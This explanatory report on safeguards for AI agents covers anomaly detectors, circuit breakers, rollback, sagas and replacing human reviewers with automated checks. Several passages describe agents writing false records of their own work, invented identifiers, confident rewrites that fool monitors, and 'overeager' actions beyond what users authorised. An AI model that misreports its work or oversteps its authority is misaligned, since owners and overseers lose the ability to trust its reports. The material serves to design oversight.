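The safety gain is more convincing than the perfect detection score, because it results from the timing of the intervention and should appear wherever a detector catches faults soon enough.

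### Detectors tested on agent runs

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a larger set of runs. It recorded thousands of them from two groups of agents, one that answered questions about the stock market and one that did research and writing. It compared detectors trained on labelled failures with detectors trained only on normal runs. The second kind is more practical for a company with few recorded failures.

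*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a detector that uses a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while deciding what to do. The detector measures how far the activations at each step are from the average in trusted successful runs. The step farthest from that average sets the run's score. The method suits firms that run their own models, because a company that rents one over the internet usually can't see its activations.

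The table's last column shows the share of alarms that would be real if only 1% of runs failed. That column's figures for Pathak and colleagues and for Advani, and most of the false alarm rates, are calculated from the published results.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms in the test | Real alarms if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, stock market, labelled failures | 97% | 0.4% | 99.8% | 73% |
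| Pathak and colleagues, writing, labelled failures | 99% | 12% | 93% | 8% |
| Pathak and colleagues, stock market, normal runs only | 96% | 3% | 98% | 23% |
| Pathak and colleagues, writing, normal runs only | 98% | 24% | 88% | 4% |
| Advani, text classifier | 72% | 5% | 50% | 12% |
| Naagarajan and Streif, activations | 63% | 10% | Not given | 6% |

Pathak and colleagues' detectors look excellent in the test partly because more than 60% of the runs were anomalous. The best result in the last column is based on one false alarm among about 270 normal runs, so the true figure could be much lower.

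Their definition of an anomaly also made the task easier. They labelled a run as anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once, and the detectors' most important features included counts of tools and steps. Some of those repeated calls were probably harmless. The anomalies the detectors missed were short runs that took a wrong path without loops or errors, which may be the ones an owner most needs to know about.

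*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used an artificial mix, with one planted anomaly for every normal run in a set of more than 60,000. General-purpose models struggled to spot the anomalies and did even worse at finding the step where each began. A small model trained for the task did better. The design checks a run at fixed intervals, which saves computation but adds delay. If a detector checks every ten actions, a fault goes unchecked for about five actions on average.

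Asking a language model to judge whether a run succeeded worked badly in two of these studies. Advani tried five models with several kinds of instructions and never got an AUROC above 0.65 on customer-service tasks, even after giving the judges the full task specification. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it rated riskiest, the best judge caught 13% of false successes and a simple text classifier caught 72%. The judges took confident closing messages, which false successes contain, as evidence of success.

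The judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested had the opposite problem and labeled 99% of runs as failures. About 90% of the runs had failed, so it was often right, but its verdicts did not help identify the successes. Its AUROC was 0.433, compared with 0.787 for the activation detector and 0.640 for transcript length alone. On failures without a tool error, the activation detector scored only 0.624, a little better than guessing.

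### Slow drift and changes in what is normal

The cumulative sum test detects a sudden jump in errors more easily than a small rise. If the share of wrong prices rises from 1% to 3%, the version with the 30-point threshold takes nearly an hour and a half on average to raise an alarm. By then the agent has set about 26 wrong prices, compared with 5 when the share jumps to 20%.

An anomaly detector may miss a change that happens slowly enough. Suppose the agent lowers the price of a case of mugs by 1% a day. After 30 days the price has fallen from 84 euros to about 62, which is still above the shop's minimum of 60. A detector that compares each price with the previous day's finds only tiny changes. One that keeps updating its baseline from recent data comes to classify the low prices as normal. Comparing the current price with the price a month ago would reveal the drop, but it would also flag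 products whose prices fell because the supplier lowered its own.

Relearning is hard to avoid because normal behaviour also changes for good reasons. For example, the owner may add products, change suppliers or upgrade the agent's model. Naagarajan and Streif found that what their detector learned about one agent's normal runs didn't carry over to another agent, so each new agent needs its own set of trusted runs. In their tests, five trusted runs were enough to keep the results stable, and the detector still worked when about 30% of the supposedly normal runs were unlabelled failures.

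Detectors can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the agent. Naagarajan and Streif tested one that compared a run's text with the text of successful runs. It scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547, close to guessing, when another model did. The activation detector's score hardly changed when they switched models.

Advani's classifier lost accuracy in a similar way. Its AUROC was 0.83 on new tasks of a familiar kind, but about 0.69 when it moved between airline and retail work, and 0.73 when it was trained on 2024 models and tested on newer ones. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome raised the airline and retail score to 0.79–0.83. The mug shop could collect those examples, but until it did, it would be monitoring a new agent with a detector tuned to the old one.

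### When the detector believes the same wrong data

A detector can miss an agent's error if both rely on the same bad information. Suppose a supplier's file lists the cost of a case of mugs as 5 euros instead of 60. The agent adds its usual 40% markup and sets a price of 7 euros. A detector that looks for unusual markups reads the same file, finds the usual one and raises no alarm.

A detector that also checked last week's price would catch this, because the price has fallen by 92%. The old price helps because it did not come from the faulty file. Invoices the shop has already paid would help for the same reason, but a second detector that reads the supplier's file would not, because it would be using the same faulty data.

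Language-model agents can produce some of the bad information themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that conventional programs log by fixed procedures, whereas an agent writes some of the records that a detector relies on. If the agent writes that it checked the stock when it didn't, a detector that reads only its messages has no evidence that the claim is false. In a small test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of classifiers and AI judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. Reading the database directly avoids this problem, unless the agent also wrote the wrong value there.

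## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

An alarm limits the damage only if something then stops the agent or repairs what it did. In the earlier example, the mug shop's pricing agent uses last year's costs, and 120 wrong prices are live before the alarm comes. Stopping the agent prevents more wrong prices, but customers can still buy at the 120 already live.

The shop can respond in four ways, each of which leaves something unsolved:

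| Response | In the mug shop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | Stop its program | The wrong prices stay live, and jobs it has already scheduled may still run |
| Withdraw its permissions | Cancel its login to the price database | The wrong prices stay live, and any other login it has still works |
| Slow it down | Allow one change a minute instead of ten | Wrong prices still go live, but more slowly |
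| Put the live system into a safe condition | Take the 120 products off sale | The shop loses sales, and the agent may put the products back |

Slowing the agent makes sense when the alarm may well be false, because a healthy agent can continue some of its work. If the alarm is probably right, the shop should cancel the agent's login before repairing the prices, because otherwise the agent could overwrite the repairs.

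### When halting does harm

Halting an agent partway through a change can leave the system worse off than either finishing the change or never starting it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs failures in cloud services without human help. In one example, an agent upgrades a faulty service by shutting down every running copy, installing a patch and starting three new copies. The paper measures how severe a failure is with a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. During the upgrade, this severity score rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11. Halting the agent at the peak would leave customers with no service.

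Ideally, the agent would stop only between complete changes, or another program would finish or reverse the interrupted change. But if the next step is dangerous, the agent has to stop at once, and somebody must deal with the half-finished change.

Other services need continuous control. Suppose an agent adjusts the number of servers to match the number of customers. If an alarm halts it at 3:00 with ten servers running, the website may fail by noon, when it needs forty. A safe condition here would be a fixed number of servers large enough for the busiest hour, which wastes money but requires no further decisions. AWS's engineers were able to switch off the automatic removal of capacity for a similar reason, since keeping a few faulty machines in use was safer than losing many working ones.

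Designers have to choose the safe condition in advance because there may be no time to work it out after the alarm. A program simpler than the agent should be able to put the system into that condition.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker in software sits between a program and a service that the program calls. Like the electrical device, it cuts the connection when something goes wrong. It has three states:

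- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
- **Open:** after too many failures in a set period, the breaker refuses every call immediately, which gives an overloaded service time to recover.
- **Half-open:** after a wait, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

A circuit breaker works well against retry storms, because calls to an overloaded database visibly fail. But if an agent prices a case of mugs at 7 euros instead of 84, the database accepts the change without an error, so an ordinary breaker would stay closed. To catch such errors, the shop would have to connect the breaker to its anomaly detector.

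Trials are less informative for the same reason. Suppose a fault makes the agent get 20% of its prices wrong, and the half-open breaker allows five trial changes. Even with a perfect check on each price, all five will be right about 33% of the time, and the breaker will close and let the faulty agent resume. Twenty trial changes would reduce that chance to about 1%, but a healthy agent that gets 1% of prices wrong would then fail the trial 18% of the time.

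The decision to reset the breaker therefore depends on what opened it. After a run of failed database calls, the breaker can reset itself, because a mistaken reset causes only a few more failed calls. After a run of wrong prices, somebody should find the cause before resetting it. The agent should not have permission to reset its own breaker in either case.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets where agents trade. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit the speed of particular agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential agent activity. After a halt, full operation would resume only once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained. This is safer than restarting on a timer, but it can be slow if a person has to classify the anomaly. If the mug shop's breaker opens at 2:00 and the owner sees the alarm at 7:00,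 the shop misses 3,000 price changes.

### From one frozen agent to a full stop

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, give a detailed design for freezing a single agent and, if trouble continues, stopping everything. It is for agents with different owners that work together on a job, called a mission, under rules recorded on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). A monitor called the Guardian freezes an agent if it does any of the following during one task:

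- makes more than 40 tool calls
- sends or receives more than 120 messages
- produces output that differs from its usual output by more than two standard deviations

A separate model turns each of the agent's outputs into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the output's meaning. The Guardian measures how far this list is from the average for the agent's last 20 completed tasks. It freezes the agent for unusual output only if a second model, from another company, also flags it.

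A freeze halts the agent immediately and saves its context, tool calls, messages and partial output. A person then decides whether to dismiss the alarm and restart the task, restart it with clearer instructions, give it to another agent or end the mission. If the agent charged a customer before the freeze, restarting the task could charge her again unless the payment system detects the duplicate.

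The design stops the whole mission after more than three freezes within 20 minutes, though another passage sets the threshold at three. The difference matters because of false alarms. Ruan and Zhang expect a healthy output to cross the two-standard-deviation line about 2.28% of the time if the differences follow a bell curve. If the agents on a mission produce 100 outputs in 20 minutes and false alarms are independent, healthy agents would cause at least three freezes about 40% of the time and at least four about 20% of the time. Requiring two models to agree should lower these figures, but how much depends on how often both make the same mistake.

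Ruan and Zhang also warn that an attacker could force a full stop by provoking three harmless-looking anomalies within 19 minutes. They suggest three countermeasures. The system would allow agents with good records more freezes before a full stop, up to six for the best. People could remove false alarms from the count. And each time people cleared a full stop, the system would double the period over which it counts freezes, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. This last measure seems to help an attacker, who would have more time to cause the required number of freezes.

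The thresholds are largely untested. Ruan and Zhang say they calibrated the threshold for unusual output on 500 recorded runs from pilot missions, but they don't report how often it raises false alarms or misses faults. The main experiments were still in progress as of the paper's April 2026 version.

### Snapshots and rollback

Once the agent has stopped, the shop can restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the system's state. Suppose it took one at 9:00, the agent began using last year's costs at 9:38, and the alarm came at 9:50. Restoring the snapshot removes the 120 wrong prices, but also the 380 changes the agent made before the fault. If the same database holds orders, the shop also loses 50 minutes of orders that customers have already paid for.

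With a snapshot every ten minutes, the shop could return to 9:30 and lose only 80 of the earlier price changes. The snapshots also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, unlike the backups that PocketOS kept in the same volume as its database.

A more selective method is to record the old value before each change and then undo only the agent's changes, starting with the latest. Suppose the agent cut the price of a case from 84 euros to 60 and then to 7. Undoing the second cut restores 60, and then undoing the first restores 84. In the opposite order, the price would end at 60.

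The STRATUS agents use this method on cloud systems. For each attempted repair, the system follows four steps:

1. It records the current state and prevents any other agent from making changes.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, and the system keeps a list of what each one changed.
3. The system measures the severity of the trouble again.
4. If the system is still running and the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent works back through the list.

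Every action must have a way to undo it. STRATUS rejects destructive commands or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues prove that, if undoing always restores the earlier state exactly, no completed attempt can leave the system in a more severe state than it started in.

STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as the best earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. This held for all the models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the agent's ability to undo its actions, because an agent that can safely reverse a failed repair can try another.

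The proof covers the state only before and after each attempt. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Other agents never see the rise, but customers using the service at the time would. The severity score also has to reflect the harm. Pricing a case of mugs at 7 euros sets off no server alert, so a system that relied on this score would keep the change.

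Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo isn't practical for everything, particularly when an action has effects outside the system. STRATUS also allows only one agent at a time to make changes, which avoids conflicts but would slow down a large team.

Undoing one action may require undoing others that relied on it. In the earlier example of the late rejection, the agent had used the 7-euro price of a case to set the price of a gift set. Restoring the case to 84 euros would leave the gift set too cheap. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) keeps a map of which actions depend on which. When one fails, the system finds the later actions that relied on it and rolls back or replans only those. It also logs each action as complete or incomplete, so the agent can use the log after a crash to find the actions it needs to check.

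### Sagas and compensating actions

The shop can restore its own database, but not a customer's bank account or a parcel carrier's records. For those, it needs compensating actions, which offset earlier actions without erasing them. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced the saga, which divides a long job into smaller steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

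An order at the mug shop might have three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge the customer 84 euros | Refund 84 euros |
| 2 | Reserve a case of mugs | Release the case |
| 3 | Ship the case | Arrange a return |

Suppose step 3 fails because the carrier rejects the address. Nothing has left the warehouse, so there is nothing to undo in step 3. The system releases the case and then refunds the 84 euros.

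The shop's stock and the customer's balance are back where they started, but some effects remain. The payment company may keep its fee. If this was the last case, another customer may have seen "sold out" and left. The stock agent may have ordered a replacement. A saga lets other programs see and act on each step before the job is finished, so compensation can come too late to prevent those actions.

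Compensating actions can also fail. Suppose the payment company makes the refund, but its confirmation gets lost. If the shop tries again, it may refund the customer twice. Giving each refund a unique number solves this, because the payment company can recognise the second request as a repeat.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. In its main example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, the system can cancel the four earlier bookings in reverse order, paying any cancellation fees. It also records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

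For each booking, SagaLLM keeps the confirmation number, the cancellation terms and the agent's reasons outside the model's context, because a model may lose track of such details during a long job. Chang and Geng tested four models on planning problems in March 2025. In one problem, a family had to coordinate airport pickups and cooking for a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner, and a flight was then delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM instead returns everyone to their last saved state in the plan, restores the original constraints and schedules again.

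Changing a plan is much easier than cancelling a real booking, so this example shows little about whether compensation would work in practice. Evidence from agents in everyday use is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, finds that evidence for agent safeguards such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It identifies only one study of agent applications in production, not counting agents that operate cloud systems.

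### When the customer has already acted

Now suppose the mug shop emails a confirmation as soon as it charges the customer. She needs the mugs for a party on Saturday, so she turns down another shop's offer of the same case for 80 euros. On Friday the shipment fails and she gets her refund. By then the only shop that can deliver in time charges 110 euros, so she pays 30 euros more than if the mug shop had never accepted her order.

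The saga has worked as designed, but the shop's records don't include the 30 euros. The shop could offer a voucher or pay for a courier, but someone would have to learn what the customer had done and decide what was fair.

Compensation is even harder if the shop finds the mistake after delivery. The later it finds the mistake, the more its recovery depends on people it doesn't control. A customer who bought the case for 7 euros can't return the mugs if she has given them away. The shop can ask her for the missing 77 euros, but it can't include her payment in an automatic undo.

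### Holding effects back

The shop can avoid some of these problems by delaying the actions that are hardest to undo. It could first reserve the case and ask the bank to set aside 84 euros without taking the money. Once the carrier accepted the parcel, the shop would take the payment and send the confirmation. If the carrier refused, the shop would release the case and the money, and the customer would never have been promised the mugs.

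The system can't hold back everything. The shop can't hand over a parcel provisionally, so it should complete all its checks first. Holding effects back also makes the customer wait longer for an answer and prevents anyone else from buying the reserved case. This matters little for a few minutes, but over several days the shop could lose sales to customers who would have bought the case.

### Finding the first wrong step

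To undo the right actions, the system has to know where the failure began. Rolling back too little keeps the original mistake and may let the failure repeat, while rolling back too far discards good work. Knight Capital's staff misjudged the cause of their failure and made it worse by removing correct code.

The first visible sign of trouble is a poor guide to how far back to undo an agent's actions. In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the decisive error typically came well before that sign, so undoing only the last few steps would have left the error in place.

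Who&When, a study of failures in groups of agents, defines the faulty step by asking what would have happened without it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, put the definition formally. Let σ be the record of a run, and let f(σ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i corrected. Step i is the faulty one if:

f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

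In other words, the run failed, but it would have succeeded if the agent had got that step right.

More than one step can meet the definition, or none. Suppose the pricing agent misreads a cost and then uses the misread figure to set a wrong price. Correcting either step would give the right price, so both qualify, and the system should go back to the earlier one. If the agent instead makes two unrelated mistakes, each enough to spoil the task, the task still fails when only one is corrected, so neither qualifies.

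Wang, Li and colleagues add that the cause of a failure may lie in the instructions the agent received before it started, and that a run can succeed despite faulty reasoning. On a live system, nobody can rerun the same events with one step corrected, such as a morning's sales with the same customers and a different price, so a program has to infer the faulty step from the records.

Automatic methods for doing this are still weak. General-purpose models did badly in the *TrajAD* tests. A small model did better, but it had the advantage of training on similar artificial faults. Wang and colleagues describe current practice in agent operations as fragmented and mostly after the fact.

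In one experiment with planted faults, finding the step where a fault began made recovery faster but no safer, because some actions could not be undone. For the same reason, half of the runs were still unsafe after repair at the end of the run.

If it is unclear when the errors began, the system can undo more actions than seems necessary and repeat the work. For the pricing agent, redoing 100 price changes takes ten minutes. For an agent that sends parcels, undoing 100 steps could mean asking dozens of customers to return orders that were correct.

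## Whether automated checks can replace the reviewer

Automatic checks don't have to be perfect to replace a reviewer. They only have to leave the shop no worse off than the review it actually gets. The argument that they can rests on four premises:

- The checks catch what a reviewer would catch.
- They act before a wrong action does harm.
- They don't fail on the same cases as the agent.
- The shop can repair whatever gets through.

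If all four conditions hold, a reviewer adds only delay and cost. The conditions may hold for one kind of action and fail for another, so automated checks might be able to replace the reviewer for price changes but not for deleting a database.

### Do the checks catch what a reviewer would?

Anthropic has already replaced user approval with an automatic check in Claude Code, a widely used product. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a language model acts as a classifier and decides whether to allow or block an action.

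According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

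This is strong evidence against routine approval of single commands but weaker evidence against careful review, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer. Users do push back on some requests, and by Anthropic's own figures they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the mistakes made by a classifier that checks an agent's actions. Some actions skip the classifier, such as reading files, or editing files inside the project, where users can inspect the changes through version control. For the rest, a fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its staff and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which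 an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a pull request might overwrite the code's shared history. Only the user knows whether she meant that, so the classifier has to infer it. The first premise is therefore most doubtful when the right action depends on someone's intent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action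 carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Anthropic used a model to check sessions that its safety systems had flagged for serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained such an action, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

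### Acting in time, and the cost of waiting

A rule or classifier that runs before an action can stop it in time, but a detector that waits for strange sales figures can't, so the second premise rules out part of what anomaly detection offers. This isn't a reason to prefer the reviewer, though, because if she looks at one price at a time, she would miss many of the same slow-moving faults.

Waiting for a person to approve a change can also cause losses, because the old state stays live in the meantime. Suppose a supplier raises its price for a case of mugs from 60 euros to 90 at 9:00. The agent immediately proposes raising the shop's price from 84 euros to 126, but the manager doesn't approve it until noon. If the shop sells five cases an hour, it loses 6 euros on each of 15 cases, or 90 euros in total, even though the agent proposed the right price at 9:00.

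Requests for human approval sometimes go unanswered. Ao, Fang and Xu (2026), in *RecSys Factory*, describe an approval system at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In an eight-day pilot with 16 runs, one run was still waiting for a response at the end. The pilot is far too small to estimate how often this happens, but every approval system needs a rule for it. Auto mode hands the decision to the user after blocking an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, and ends the program if no user is present.

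One argument for human review is that the delay gives people time to notice a fault. This argument is strong for actions that are hard to undo but weak for 600 price changes an hour.

### When safeguards fail together

A correlated failure occurs when two safeguards, or an agent and its safeguard, fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Correlated failures can make a set of checks look much better than it is.

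Suppose the mug shop's agent sets 6 wrong prices an hour and the shop's rules stop 60% of them, leaving 2.4. If a detector stops 90% of those before they go live, 0.24 an hour remain, or about two in an eight-hour day. If it stops only half, 1.2 an hour remain, or nearly ten a day.

The detector's overall score can hide this problem. Suppose it is tested on all 6 wrong prices and catches the 3.6 that the rules also stop, plus half of the other 2.4. That is 4.8 of 6, or 80%. An owner who assumed the detector would also catch 80% of the errors that pass the rules would expect 0.48 an hour to get through, when the actual number is 1.2. To find the detector's catch rate for these errors, she has to test it on errors that have already passed the rules.

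The risk that a checker will share the agent's errors is greatest when both are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%.

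Models from the same company agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even after adjusting for shared companies and designs. Using a more accurate checker from another company may therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones independent of the agent's.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) used questions about medical images to test whether models approve wrong answers, rather than whether they choose the same ones. Each model judged wrong answers from six models without knowing which had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how hard each error was to spot, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. A detector tested on planted faults may therefore do worse on mistakes that its own model makes.

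### Adding more judges

A company might try to solve this with a panel of models. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product information for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge set-ups. At that correlation, the 21 set-ups are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

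Other panels show similar losses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. Mixing model families does help somewhat. In the *SynthAVE* tests, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

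The evidence on whether panels beat their best member is mixed. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its judges. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The correct answer often lost the vote because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

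### Checks that fail differently

A conventional program can catch mistakes that look plausible to a language model. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney whose agents diagnose problems in the software that recommends films and programmes to viewers. In one early run, an agent cited 904 invented session identifiers and attached real collection names to them. A simple program now removes any identifier that doesn't appear in the input, however convincing it looks. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) similarly recommends combining models from several companies with conventional programs, though it doesn't measure the benefit.

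A checker can also be less prone to the agent's mistakes if it doesn't read the agent's explanations. Claude Code's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the results of its tools, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. But without them, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a real search from one the agent made up.

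People's errors can also be correlated with an automated checker's. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). The other 110 got past both, compared with about 100 if their failures had been independent. A distracted reviewer would therefore have helped least with the commands that the classifier missed. A careful reviewer who knew the project might have done much better, but the experiment didn't include one.

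### What gets through

Correlated failure matters less if the shop can repair the damage. If each wrong price costs 10 euros, as in the earlier example, missing 0.24 wrong prices an hour costs the shop about 19 euros a day, and missing 1.2 an hour costs 96 euros. A manager who spends six seconds on each price change and catches 70% of the wrong ones misses 1.8 an hour, which costs 144 euros a day on top of her salary. For ordinary price changes, replacing her with automated checks therefore still makes sense, even if the rules and the detector often fail together.

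The case for replacing the reviewer with automated checks fails for actions that nobody can repair, such as deleting the price database, because a good average over thousands of price changes wouldn't make up for the loss. Some wrong prices are also beyond repair, such as one so low that thousands of customers order before the shop notices. The 10 euros is an average, so the shop also needs limits that keep any one mistake from costing far more.

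### Three designs from recommender engineering

Three recommender projects from 2026 use agents to work on the software that makes the recommendations, but they divide the work between agent and reviewer differently.

| System | What agents do without approval | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AURA (Disney) | Read data, diagnose problems and write code in an isolated copy | Before any code change takes effect |
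| RecSys Factory (Tencent) | Run established procedures and choose among limited options | At set points, such as before retrying a failed training run with new settings |
| Auto-RecSys (Meta) | In autonomous mode, run whole experiments | When choosing ideas, or when the system asks for help |

AURA is an advisory system. Its agents can't change live data, and a named engineer is responsible for every change that ships. AURA proposed two plausible software changes to address its most common complaint, that viewers were seeing genres they don't like. Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky ran an automatic test of both before using either on customers, and neither improved the recommendations for the affected viewers. An engineer probably couldn't have learned this from reading the code alone, and might well have approved both changes.

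RecSys Factory lets an agent act only within procedures that engineers have already defined. If a training run fails, the agent diagnoses the cause and suggests new settings, and an operator approves them, rejects them or supplies others. When the agent's confidence is below 0.4, the system disables the approve button, so the operator has to write the settings herself.

Ao and colleagues reject the common idea of asking a person only when the agent is unsure. Their main reason is accountability, since changes affect shared systems and the company wants a record of who approved what. But a signature doesn't show that the person caught any errors, and the company could equally log who had authorised the agent to act alone. Their other reason, which bears more directly on the first premise, is that operators sometimes knew about an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had written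 down for the agent. An agent can be highly confident while missing such a fact.

Meta's system, described in *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), goes furthest. Its interactive mode pauses at four checkpoints: choosing an idea, reviewing the code, submitting the training job and reviewing the results. Its autonomous mode skips all four. The paper favours the autonomous mode only for low-risk ideas, and only once the system has a mature "playbook", a file of instructions and past mistakes for the model it is working on. The main risk the paper names is wasting expensive training time on weak ideas, which is much easier to accept than harm to customers.

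The evaluation covered 31 experiments on one recommender model. As the playbook improved, the number of steps spent fixing operational failures fell from 4.0 to 1.3 per experiment. Then engineers changed the baseline model that the system compared its experiments against, and the next five experiments all needed repairs. Once the playbook included the new lessons, the average fell to 0.5. The earlier improvement was therefore little evidence of how the system would cope with new conditions. The count also leaves out mistakes in the agents' code, so it can't show whether skipping code review was safe.

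Li and colleagues suggest that future versions request review when confidence is low, a decision is expensive or the situation is new. Cost and novelty are safer guides than confidence because people can judge them without trusting the agent, while confidence comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

### Removing review in stages

The four premises suggest separate rules for reversibility, value and track record. A reviewer should still check any action that nobody can undo, however good the agent's record, unless the shop can first make the action reversible, for instance by delaying deletions for 48 hours. The value at risk should stay below what the shop can afford to lose before anyone notices a problem. The agent's record should come from the same kind of action, done with the same model, tools and data sources.

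For the mug shop, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Price change of up to 10% | Yes, except for orders already placed | Remove after a good record, with a cap on total price cuts |
| Price cut of more than 30% | Only partly, once customers order | Keep, and leave the old price if nobody answers |
| Refund of more than 200 euros | Rarely | Keep |
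| Deleting the price table | Not fully, even with a backup | Withdraw the permission, or require a second person |

The owner could remove review from the small price changes in four stages:

1. The checks run alongside the manager without blocking anything, and the shop records what each of them catches.
2. The checks start blocking changes, and the manager carefully reviews a sample of those that pass before they go live.
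3. If the sample is good enough, small price changes go live without review. The manager still inspects a few each hour afterwards.
4. The owner raises the limits gradually, and returns to the second stage whenever the model, the tools or a supplier's data format changes.

The manager would usually discover the problem in the correlated example by checking 1,500 changes that have passed the automatic checks. In that example, 1.2 wrong prices get through among 600 changes an hour, or about 1 in 500. At that rate, she would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors in the sample. Checking it would take 25 hours at a minute per change. The shop should also plant some known errors to test whether she is still paying attention.

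The manager can't use records to justify removing review from actions that could, in rare cases, cause a disaster. To rule out, with the same confidence, a fault that occurs once in a million actions, the manager would have to inspect about 3 million, which would take 50,000 hours. For actions that could cause a disaster, the shop has to rely on permissions, delays and backups.

Anthropic's auto mode also matches oversight to risk. Edits that users can reverse through version control need no approval, a classifier judges riskier actions, and users who want to send secrets outside the company have to leave auto mode or do it themselves. Anthropic advises users to review major production changes by hand, which suggests that human review of those changes should be among the last to be replaced, if it is replaced at all.

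### Two legal answers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that prices mugs probably falls outside the rule.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A company could comply through monitoring, provided the overseer can intervene in practice. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

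These duties don't apply yet. They would have started in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The US market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, relies on automatic controls rather than people to check individual orders. Brokers must still review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

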